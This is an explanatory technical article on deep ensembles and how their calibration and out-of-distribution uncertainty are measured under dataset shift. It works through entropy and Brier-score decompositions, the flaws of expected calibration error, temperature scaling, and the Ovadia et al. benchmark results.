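# Calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty of deep ensembles under dataset shift

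## What a deep ensemble is and how its inputs can shift

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data and used as one model by averaging their predicted probabilities. Averaging usually raises accuracy, but the main interest is in how confident a user should be in each prediction. After training, a network that reads medical scans or steers a car receives new data, which drift from the training data when, for example, the hospital buys a different scanner or it snows. The network still produces probabilities when this happens. Deep ensembles have a reputation for probabilities that stay reliable for longer than those of other methods, but researchers disagree about how far this reputation is justified and what explains it.

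### From an input to a probability

A classifier works from a fixed list of K classes. For each input, its last layer computes K numbers called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the correct label of each training example gets a high probability.

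The K probabilities always sum to one, so a network whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" cannot output "neither". Given a photograph of a teapot, it can at best assign 0.5 to each class, and nothing in its training pushes it to do so.

### The ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. Take M copies of one architecture and give each copy different random starting weights. Train every copy on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. At prediction time, run the input through all M networks (the members) and average their probabilities:

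p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

Their recommended default is M = 5.

A different random start is enough to make the members differ, because the training loss of a neural network has many separate low points and runs that begin in different places tend to end in different ones. The resulting networks are about equally accurate but give different answers on some inputs. Older ensemble methods varied their members by training each one on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and found that it made performance worse. A resample of N examples, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. The original method also included extra training on slightly perturbed inputs, which its pseudocode marks as optional and later descriptions mostly leave out.

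The ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Averaging their logits instead would give a different model. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 to the same class. The average probability is about 0.80, while averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives about 0.92.

For regression, where the target is a number such as tomorrow's temperature, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's prediction is a mixture of M bell curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate by a single bell curve with the same mean and variance as the mixture.

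An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey that ranks deep ensembles as the field's de facto gold standard, lists this as their main limitation.

Deep ensembles began as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which replace the single best setting of the weights with a probability distribution over all settings, given the data. Computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for any network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Two of these approximations are often compared with deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network several times, switching off a random subset of units each time, and averages the results. Variational inference fits a simple distribution,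 typically an independent bell curve for each weight, to the true one, then samples weights from it and averages the predictions. Both methods get their varied predictions from one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble trains several from scratch.

### What can change between training and use

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set. Dataset shift includes changes in how common each class is, as when a pandemic makes a cough much more likely to indicate one particular disease. The dispute over ensembles mostly concerns changes in the inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks, can illustrate these changes.

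Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the true label is still one of the known classes. For example, the correct label for a blurred photograph of a cat is still "cat", but the blur makes the image harder to classify.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the strict sense, belongs to none of the known classes, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The input is near-OOD if it closely resembles the training data and far-OOD if it plainly does not, though there is no sharp line between the two. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for dogs but none for wolves, a photograph of a wolf is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. In research on CIFAR-10 networks, the usual near-OOD dataset is CIFAR-100, a companion set of photographs with other classes, and the usual far-OOD dataset is the digits of MNIST (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).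 Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect because a detector easily confuses them with familiar data.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely enough to cause misunderstandings. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for test sets of corrupted or newly collected photographs whose labels are all among the known classes. Its results are therefore about covariate shift, and do not by themselves establish anything about inputs from unknown classes.

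In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe the different behaviour they want from a model in each of these two situations. Under covariate shift, accuracy will drop, and confidence should drop with it. If blur lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60%, its average confidence should also fall to about 60%. Users can then still take the probabilities at face value, or hand the doubtful cases to a person.

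On OOD inputs, none of the model's classes is correct, so there is no accuracy for its confidence to match. Its confidence should simply be low, with the probability spread over many classes, but it should still have justified confidence on familiar inputs. A ten-class model that assigned 10% to every class on every input would have appropriate uncertainty on wolves, which are not among its classes, but would be useless for classifying cats.

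### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

Unlike a single network, an ensemble shows how much its members' predictions vary. Two ensembles can make the same average prediction but differ in this spread, and a standard decomposition of predictive uncertainty captures the difference.

It starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

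H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + MI

The sum on the right is the average member entropy, which measures how unsure the members are individually, whether or not they agree. MI, the mutual information, measures their disagreement. If you pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, MI is how much knowing which member you picked reduces your uncertainty about the label, on average. If all the members predict the same thing, knowing which one you picked doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so MI is zero. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the same quantity as the average divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's. The total cannot exceed ln K, so MI must be small when the members are individually very unsure.

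A second version uses variance. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p will differ. Then

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + Var

where Var is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. It has the same structure as the entropy version: total equals average member uncertainty plus disagreement. In regression the split is simpler still. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5.

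### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature interprets the average member uncertainty as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as overlapping classes or noisy labels. It interprets the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) explains the difference using an ideal observer who knows the true probability of every label for a given input. This observer would have no epistemic uncertainty but might still be unable to say which label will occur. More training data should shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

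The disagreement term is a natural place to look for OOD inputs because the ensemble lacks knowledge about them.

The split is arithmetically correct, but its interpretation is disputed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. With two classes and mutual information scaled to a maximum of 1, a learner with no information, which treats every possible probability of the first class as equally likely, scores 0.28. A learner that splits its belief equally between "certainly yes" and "certainly no" scores 1, although it has ruled out every probability in between. They also point out that the aleatoric figure is only the model's estimate. When the model has little information, this estimate will be wrong too, so ignorance also affects the part that is supposed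 to exclude it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both hold. It constructs a case in which the label depends on a hidden binary fact. No amount of data from the training source gives any information about this fact, but a single observation of another kind settles it. All the uncertainty in this case is epistemic if the term means mutual information, but none of it is if the term means uncertainty that more training data would remove. OOD inputs seem similar to this case, since another million photographs of cats and dogs may do nothing to settle how the network should treat a wolf.

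Gillis and Trappenberg take a milder view, calling the split a modelling convention that depends on the chosen models and input features. This seems the safest interpretation. "Average member uncertainty" and "disagreement" describe what the two terms compute, but experiments are needed to find out whether disagreement also tracks how unfamiliar an input is.

### Three small ensembles

Two members and two classes, "cat" and "dog", are enough to show what the split can and cannot reveal. The entropies are in nats.

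| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Ensemble's probability | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The entries follow from two entropies. A 50/50 prediction has entropy ln 2, or 0.69. A 95/5 prediction has entropy −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.20. The variance version gives the same pattern. The members at 0.95 and 0.05 have a disagreement of 0.405 out of a total of 0.5, and the other two pairs have no disagreement.

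When one member predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05, each is confident but they disagree. Their average is 0.50, which is a sensible output, and the high mutual information shows that it comes from disagreement. When both members predict 0.50, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. If the input is a wolf, this output is still appropriate, because the ensemble's confidence is as low as it can be. An alarm based on total entropy would flag the input, but one based on mutual information would miss it.

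When the two members both put 0.95 on "cat", their confidence is appropriate if the input is an ordinary cat but a failure if it is a fox, and the numbers are identical in either case. Mutual information is zero whenever all the hypotheses agree, a property that *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) states for models in general. The average member entropy is also low, so the total is low too and doesn't reveal the failure. Adding members doesn't help if they also put 0.95 on "cat".

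People who use disagreement as an alarm hope that ensemble members rarely make the same confident mistake. They reason that the training data doesn't constrain the members' predictions on inputs far from it, so those predictions should differ. Xia and Bouganis observe that demonstrations of this idea tend to use toy data with few dimensions. How often the members of a large image classifier share a confident mistake can only be found by experiment.

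### Where researchers part ways

One view is that deep ensembles are the most reliable practical method for keeping confidence calibrated when the data change. The main support for this view is the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared deep ensembles with temperature scaling (a correction to a single network's confidence) and several Bayesian approximations.

Abe and colleagues argue that ensembles do outperform their individual members, but a better single network, usually a larger one, would perform just as well as the ensemble.

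The remaining position is that a network should measure how far an input lies from its training data and lower its confidence accordingly, because ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer, as when both call the fox a cat. The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg describes one such design, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It roughly preserves distances between inputs as they pass through the network, and its output layer uses those distances to be less certain about inputs far from the training examples.

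## How predictive uncertainty is scored under shift

Suppose a network classifies 100 blurred photographs as cats or dogs. It assigns 80% probability to its chosen class every time, but only 60 of its answers are right, so it is overconfident. Researchers use about half a dozen scores for predictive uncertainty, and the choice of score affects how bad this result looks and can change which of two models ranks higher.

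### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the correct label yₙ of each example:

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(yₙ)

For the blurred photographs, the correct label had a predicted probability of 0.8 sixty times and 0.2 forty times, so the average NLL is −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2 = 0.78.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

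BS = (1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ (pₙₖ − yₙₖ)²

Some papers don't divide by K, so their values are K times larger. Each right answer here adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28.

Lower is better on both scores. On these photographs, the network does worse than a model that ignores the picture and always answers 50/50, which would get an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25.

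Both are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. If the network gave its chosen class confidence c, its expected Brier score would be 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c². This is lowest at c = 0.6, the actual accuracy, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse.

NLL penalises very confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the NLL of that example doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while its two-class Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00. Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can overemphasise tiny probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

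Neither score separates calibration from accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy across image classifiers. A method can therefore have the best NLL under blur mostly because it is more accurate.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does at least come apart into pieces. Group the predictions by confidence, and let group b hold a share w_b of them, with confidence c_b and accuracy a_b. Let a be the overall accuracy. Scoring only whether the chosen class was correct, which for two classes gives the same number as before,

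BS = Σ w_b (c_b − a_b)² − Σ w_b (a_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score splits into three terms called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation for forecasts in general. In a group of predictions with confidence c and accuracy a, each right answer adds (1 − c)² and each wrong one adds c², so the group's average is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The average of (c − a)² over the groups is the reliability term. The average of a(1 − a) over the groups equals the uncertainty term, which is a(1 − a) calculated from overall accuracy, minus the resolution term, which is the variance of the groups' accuracies.

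Reliability is the squared calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy in every group. Resolution is larger when accuracy differs more between groups, meaning that confidence separates answers that are likely right from those that are likely wrong. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have a lower Brier score than that, so its resolution has to exceed its reliability term.

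For the blurred photographs, the Brier score splits into 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.28. Suppose a second network has the same average confidence and accuracy, but assigns 90% confidence to fifty photographs and gets 70% of them right, and assigns 70% confidence to the other fifty and gets half of them right. Like the first network, it is overconfident by 20 points everywhere, so its reliability term is also 0.04. Its resolution is 0.01, which lowers its Brier score to 0.27, still worse than the 0.24 from predicting 60% every time.

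*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in this way. The first network's NLL of 0.78 consists of 0.67 for uncertainty and about 0.10 for miscalibration.

### How expected calibration error misleads

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most widely used calibration score. It sorts predictions into B bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

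ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The 100 blurred photographs all fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20. It is also 0.20 for the second network, whose better sorting makes no difference to it.

ECE is popular because "off by 20 points on average" is easy to understand. Squared calibration error is harder to interpret, but it gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. A model that is off by 20 points on every input has an ECE of 0.20, and so does a model that is off by 40 points on half its inputs and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.08.

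Unlike the squared error, ECE is not part of any proper scoring rule, and a worthless model can minimise it. On the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every input has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. A classifier with 95% accuracy and 98% confidence scores worse, with an ECE of 0.03. The Brier score ranks them correctly. It is 0.09 for the constant model and 0.008 for the trained networks, about 95% accurate, that Resin (2026) examined in *Calibration in Context*. Wu and Gales (2021) note in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that a model is perfectly calibrated whether it predicts the class frequencies or the exact true probabilities. Blur doesn't change the constant model's predictions, so the model would rank as the most robust in a shift benchmark that reported only ECE.

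Real methods can show the same problem in less extreme form. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that had scored best on a calibration metric. It adjusts each class's probability separately and skips the step that makes the probabilities sum to one. On unshifted CIFAR-100 test images, averaged over seven networks, it cut the miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003 (all these scores are multiplied by 100), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, likewise show that trivial recalibration can look state of the art unless papers report prediction quality alongside calibration.

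Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold two equal groups, one with 81% confidence and 89% accuracy, the other with 89% confidence and 81% accuracy. Both averages are 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though each group's confidence is off by 8 points. Narrower bins would expose this, but they would not help if a model had 85% confidence on equal numbers of clean and snowy photographs, with 100% accuracy on the clean ones and 70% on the snowy ones. The pooled predictions would be calibrated, since 85% of them would be right. Only scoring clean and shifted data separately would show that the model is underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second.

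The usual ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. If a model always gives 60% to "cat", 40% to "dog" and 0% to "fox", and the true labels are 60% cat and 40% fox, its ECE is zero even though its second choice is never correct.

### Why the estimate depends on bins and sample size

Calibration error is defined over infinitely many predictions, but a test set is finite. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80%. The observed accuracy may be 70% or 90% by chance, and on average it differs from 80% by about 10 points. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so differences in opposite directions do not cancel. With a thousand predictions in the bin, the average difference is about 1 point.

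Using more bins reduces the cancellation of over- and underconfidence within each bin, but makes the estimates noisier because each bin holds fewer predictions. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real CIFAR-10 network. With 200 test examples and the customary 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and the best number of bins grew with the test set. This bias matters for shift benchmarks because they often use small labelled sets, and because it differs between models with different spreads of confidence.

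Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of examples instead of equal widths, together with one of two corrected estimators. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin's gap. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that with B bins, the number of samples this estimator needs is proportional to √B, compared with B for the plain squared estimate. The sweep estimator adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from bin to bin. In a comparison of three recalibration methods on ten networks, selecting by plain ECE gave the right choice for three networks, and selecting by the sweep gave it for seven.

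Work from 2025 and 2026 has challenged binning itself. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) begins with a limit on how accurately calibration error can be estimated. For a model whose outputs cover some interval around 0.5, and for any estimator and any amount of data, there is a data distribution on which the estimator's average is at least 0.125 away from the true squared calibration error. In these distributions the calibration gap jumps between neighbouring confidences, so the result mainly shows that every estimator relies on some assumption of smoothness.

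The rankECE estimator sorts predictions by confidence, multiplies the residuals (outcome minus confidence) of neighbouring predictions, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, positive and negative products tend to cancel, so the average is close to zero. If predictions made with about 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, their residuals average −0.2 and the products average 0.04, which is the squared calibration error. The estimator requires no choice of bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true error.

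*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that squared calibration error is the improvement in Brier score from the best possible relabelling of the confidences. For the blurred photographs, relabelling 80% as 60% lowers the score from 0.28 to 0.24. The method learns a relabelling on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest. A variant of the loss extends it to the absolute gaps that ECE measures. A poor relabelling can only make the estimate too low on average. On tasks built from 176 two-class classifiers so that the true error was known, most estimators that fit and score on the same points overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which is useful under shift because the two need opposite corrections. However, it tends to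 underestimate the error. On problems with more than two classes, it typically recovered about 70% of the absolute error but only 30% of the squared error. The classifiers worked on tabular data, so these figures may not carry over to images.

Calibration measures can also reward a model for misreporting its probabilities. In August 2025, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* observed that no known calibration measure was truthful, in the sense that reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected measured error. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, explain why binned ECE is not truthful. Suppose there are 100 bins and 10,000 examples whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that reports the true probabilities has about 100 examples in each bin, and the noise in every bin gives it an error of order √(100/10,000)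 = 0.1. A model that always predicts 50% puts every example in one bin and gets a lower error, of order 0.01.

Squaring the gap and weighting each bin by the square of its share of the examples mostly fixes this, because the noise then adds the same amount whatever the model reports. Lu and colleagues need a further small correction for top-class confidence, because a model can also change which class it ranks first. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the trend between calibration and predictive quality under the usual ECE, but not under the truthful versions.

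The simplest response is to rely less on ECE. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration across domains, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main outcomes and ECE as a secondary diagnostic.

### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Proper scores can also mislead, because they can improve when the model's answers haven't changed. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax, changes the model's confidence but not its answers. In the running example, T = 3.4 lowers the confidence from 80% to 60% and the NLL from 0.78 to 0.67.

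A second model that is right 55% of the time and always assigns 55% confidence to its prediction has an NLL of 0.69, better than the network's 0.78. Once each model has its best temperature T, the network's NLL falls to 0.67 while the second model's stays at 0.69, so the network scores better. Ashukha and colleagues argue that the original comparison measured little more than which training procedure happened to end near a good temperature. They compare log-likelihoods only after giving every method its optimal T, and call the result the calibrated log-likelihood. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same data, they randomly split the test set in half, fit T on one half, score the other, swap, and average over five such splits.

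Scoring models after calibration changes the conclusions. For ResNet-50 ensembles on ImageNet, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image made the raw log-likelihood worse but the calibrated log-likelihood better. Much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks also disappeared. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) saw something similar in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*. As they increased the size of a single network, its raw negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell, rose and fell again, while its calibrated NLL only fell.

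In-distribution, the argument is hard to fault, because anyone with a validation set can fit one number.

 

Under shift the rule becomes ambiguous, and Ashukha and colleagues limit it to data from the training distribution. Suppose the cat-and-dog network is right 80% of the time on clean photographs, so that T = 1 is already its best temperature there. With that T, its NLL on blurred photographs is 0.78. Fitting T on labelled blurred photographs instead lowers the NLL to 0.67, but hides the overconfidence that a shift benchmark is meant to find. Both scores are useful because the first shows how the model will perform for a user who has no warning of the blur, and the second shows how it could perform for a user who collects labels.

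### When nobody has labelled the shifted data

Most users have plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that users then can't determine accuracy on the new data without assumptions about the kind of shift. The best temperature also depends on the missing labels.

Unlabelled data can't always show whether a classifier is still calibrated after a shift. Suppose half the patients in the training data are sick, and a medical test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A calibrated classifier using only this test predicts "sick" with 75% confidence after a positive result and "healthy" with 87.5% confidence after a negative one. At a new hospital, 84% of tests are positive, so the classifier's average confidence is 77%. Either of two shifts could produce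 this rate. If the probability of disease given each test result is unchanged (covariate shift), accuracy is also 77% and the classifier remains calibrated. If the disease has become more common but the test's error rates are unchanged (label shift), 90% of the patients are sick, accuracy is 88%, and the classifier is underconfident by 11 percentage points.

Methods that don't use labels from the new data therefore rely on assumptions. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) reweights the labelled training examples to resemble the new inputs, which requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become. This cannot work for blurred photographs if the training set has none. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on familiar data, then use the share above it on the new data as their accuracy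 estimate. Across many shifts, their estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods, but they also prove that the method must fail on some shifts. If the estimate is too high, the error carries over to the temperature, because overestimating accuracy hides overconfidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

A small labelled sample is often the better choice. With 100 labelled photographs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point gap.

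### Scores that depend on ranking

Some users don't need the probability itself, only to know which predictions to distrust. An accuracy-versus-confidence curve shows the accuracy of the predictions above each confidence threshold. At a threshold of 80%, it includes all 100 of the first network's predictions for the blurred photographs, with 60% accuracy, but only 50 of the second network's, with 70% accuracy. As Ashukha and colleagues note, this comparison is unfair because the two accuracies are measured on different numbers of photographs.

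Selective-prediction curves instead fix the number of inputs the model answers. Coverage is the share of inputs answered, starting with those the model is most confident about, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. At 50% coverage, the second network has a selective risk of 30%. The first network gives every photograph the same confidence, so the selection is random and its selective risk stays at 40%.

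The usual one-number summary is the area under this curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If the single most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, and the error keeps the curve high as coverage first increases. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs, which gives the second network 15% at half coverage. This changed the ranking of 13 ways of computing confidence on five of six datasets.

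The standard scores for OOD inputs are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this convention. Treating OOD inputs as the positive class gives a different FPR@95. Neither score reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a detector with the 95% threshold sends about 500 familiar inputs and at most 10 OOD inputs to a human reviewer.

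AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked by confidence, so a good AUROC is no evidence of good calibration. A classifier that gives 99% confidence to every cat and dog and 97% to every wolf has a perfect AUROC, yet it still labels each wolf a cat or a dog with 97% confidence. Good calibration under shift is also no evidence of a good AUROC, since a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on blurred cats and dogs may give wolves the same range of confidences as dogs, for an AUROC near 0.5.

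Calibration can't be checked on the wolves either, because none of the known classes is correct for them. The model's accuracy on them is always zero, so its calibration error would equal its average confidence, which cannot fall below 1/K with K classes. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report histograms of confidence and entropy for such inputs.

AUROC is also used to measure how well a classifier's own mistakes can be detected, but it is unsafe for comparing models this way. Each model makes different mistakes, so the detection task differs between models. Comparing models by AUROC is fair when the task is detecting OOD inputs, because those inputs are the same for every model.

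### Which score for which decision

| Decision | Score | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the costs of different actions by their probabilities | NLL if rare, confident mistakes are very costly, otherwise the Brier score | Labelled shifted data |
| Decide whether "80%" can be taken at face value | Debiased squared calibration error or V-ECE, with accuracy beside it | Labelled shifted data |
| Choose a model to recalibrate at the new site | NLL at each model's best temperature | Labelled data from that site |
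| Choose a model that nobody will recalibrate | NLL with the temperature fitted on in-distribution data | Labelled examples of likely shifts |
| Pass the most doubtful fifth of cases to a person | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Labelled shifted data |
| Raise an alarm on unknown classes | AUROC to compare detectors, then the error rates at the threshold in use | Familiar and OOD inputs, without class labels |

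## The case for ensembles as the most reliable method under shift

People who recommend deep ensembles argue that, as the data drift away from the training set, an ensemble's probabilities get worse more slowly than those of the practical alternatives. They don't claim that an ensemble stays well calibrated under severe shift. Ovadia and colleagues, whose benchmark is the main evidence for this argument, found that uncertainty estimates deteriorated with increasing shift for every method they tested.

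Ensembles are appealing partly because they are convenient. Anyone who can train one ordinary network can train five in parallel on separate machines, with almost nothing extra to tune. A Bayesian neural network is often slow to train, and its quality depends on its approximation and its prior (the distribution over weights assumed before seeing data). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to use ensembles. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is the true one and uses the data to narrow down to that model. An ensemble keeps combining its members however much data there is, which should help when none of the candidates is right. They added that even exact Bayesian averaging has no guarantee under shift. Ensembles have none either, so the case for them rests on experiments.

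### First tests on unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters in the same format. The entropy of the predictions, which should be high on such inputs, rose as they added ensemble members, much faster than it did as they added Monte Carlo dropout samples. Dropout still gave some letters a probability close to 1 of being a particular digit. The pattern was similar when they trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they trained only on dogs and tested on everything else. Adding members again increased uncertainty on the unknown classes, but they lacked the computing power to run dropout for comparison.

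They also mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, as a cautious user might. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher.

Most of these inputs are far-OOD, and the results only show that ensembles had higher entropy than dropout, which is a weak standard. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the digits-to-letters test with a different network and more methods, most methods were still confidently wrong about the letters. There was a small sign of this problem in the original experiment too, where the ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which they all mistook for the similar-looking 1.

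### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. Except on ImageNet, they tuned every method's settings with the same automatic search, so no method benefited from its inventor's skill at tuning it.

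For the image experiments, they trained residual networks, a standard design for photographs, with 20 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. They corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 shifted copies of each test set, all with known labels. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) at the median and the 75th percentile of these copies.

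| Test set | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, 75th percentile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout has a marginally lower median calibration error than the ensemble, and temperature scaling is close behind. The ensemble's advantage appears under harsher corruptions. On ImageNet, its 75th-percentile calibration error is about half that of dropout and a third that of the single network.

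ECE alone can flatter a model that predicts badly, so the Brier score is a useful check. The ensemble had the lowest Brier score at every quartile on both datasets. Dropout did not pass this check so easily. Its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than the single network's 0.733, even though its calibration error was less than half as large. The ensemble scored 0.667. (These scores add up the squared errors over the classes without dividing by the number of classes.)

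In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested it on posts from the other ten topics and on sentences from an unrelated corpus. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the other newsgroups than on familiar ones, and it also had the best accuracy at a given confidence. Ovadia and colleagues call the posts from the other newsgroups "shifted" data, but their topics are not among the model's classes, so the posts are strictly OOD.

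The benchmark is now standard teaching material, and the 2026 lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro include a reproduction of its results.

### Why temperature scaling fell behind

Temperature scaling did well on clean test data and under mild corruption, but did worse as the corruption became stronger. A temperature fitted on clean validation data softens predictions by the same rule for clean and noisy images alike, so it is too low once accuracy has dropped.

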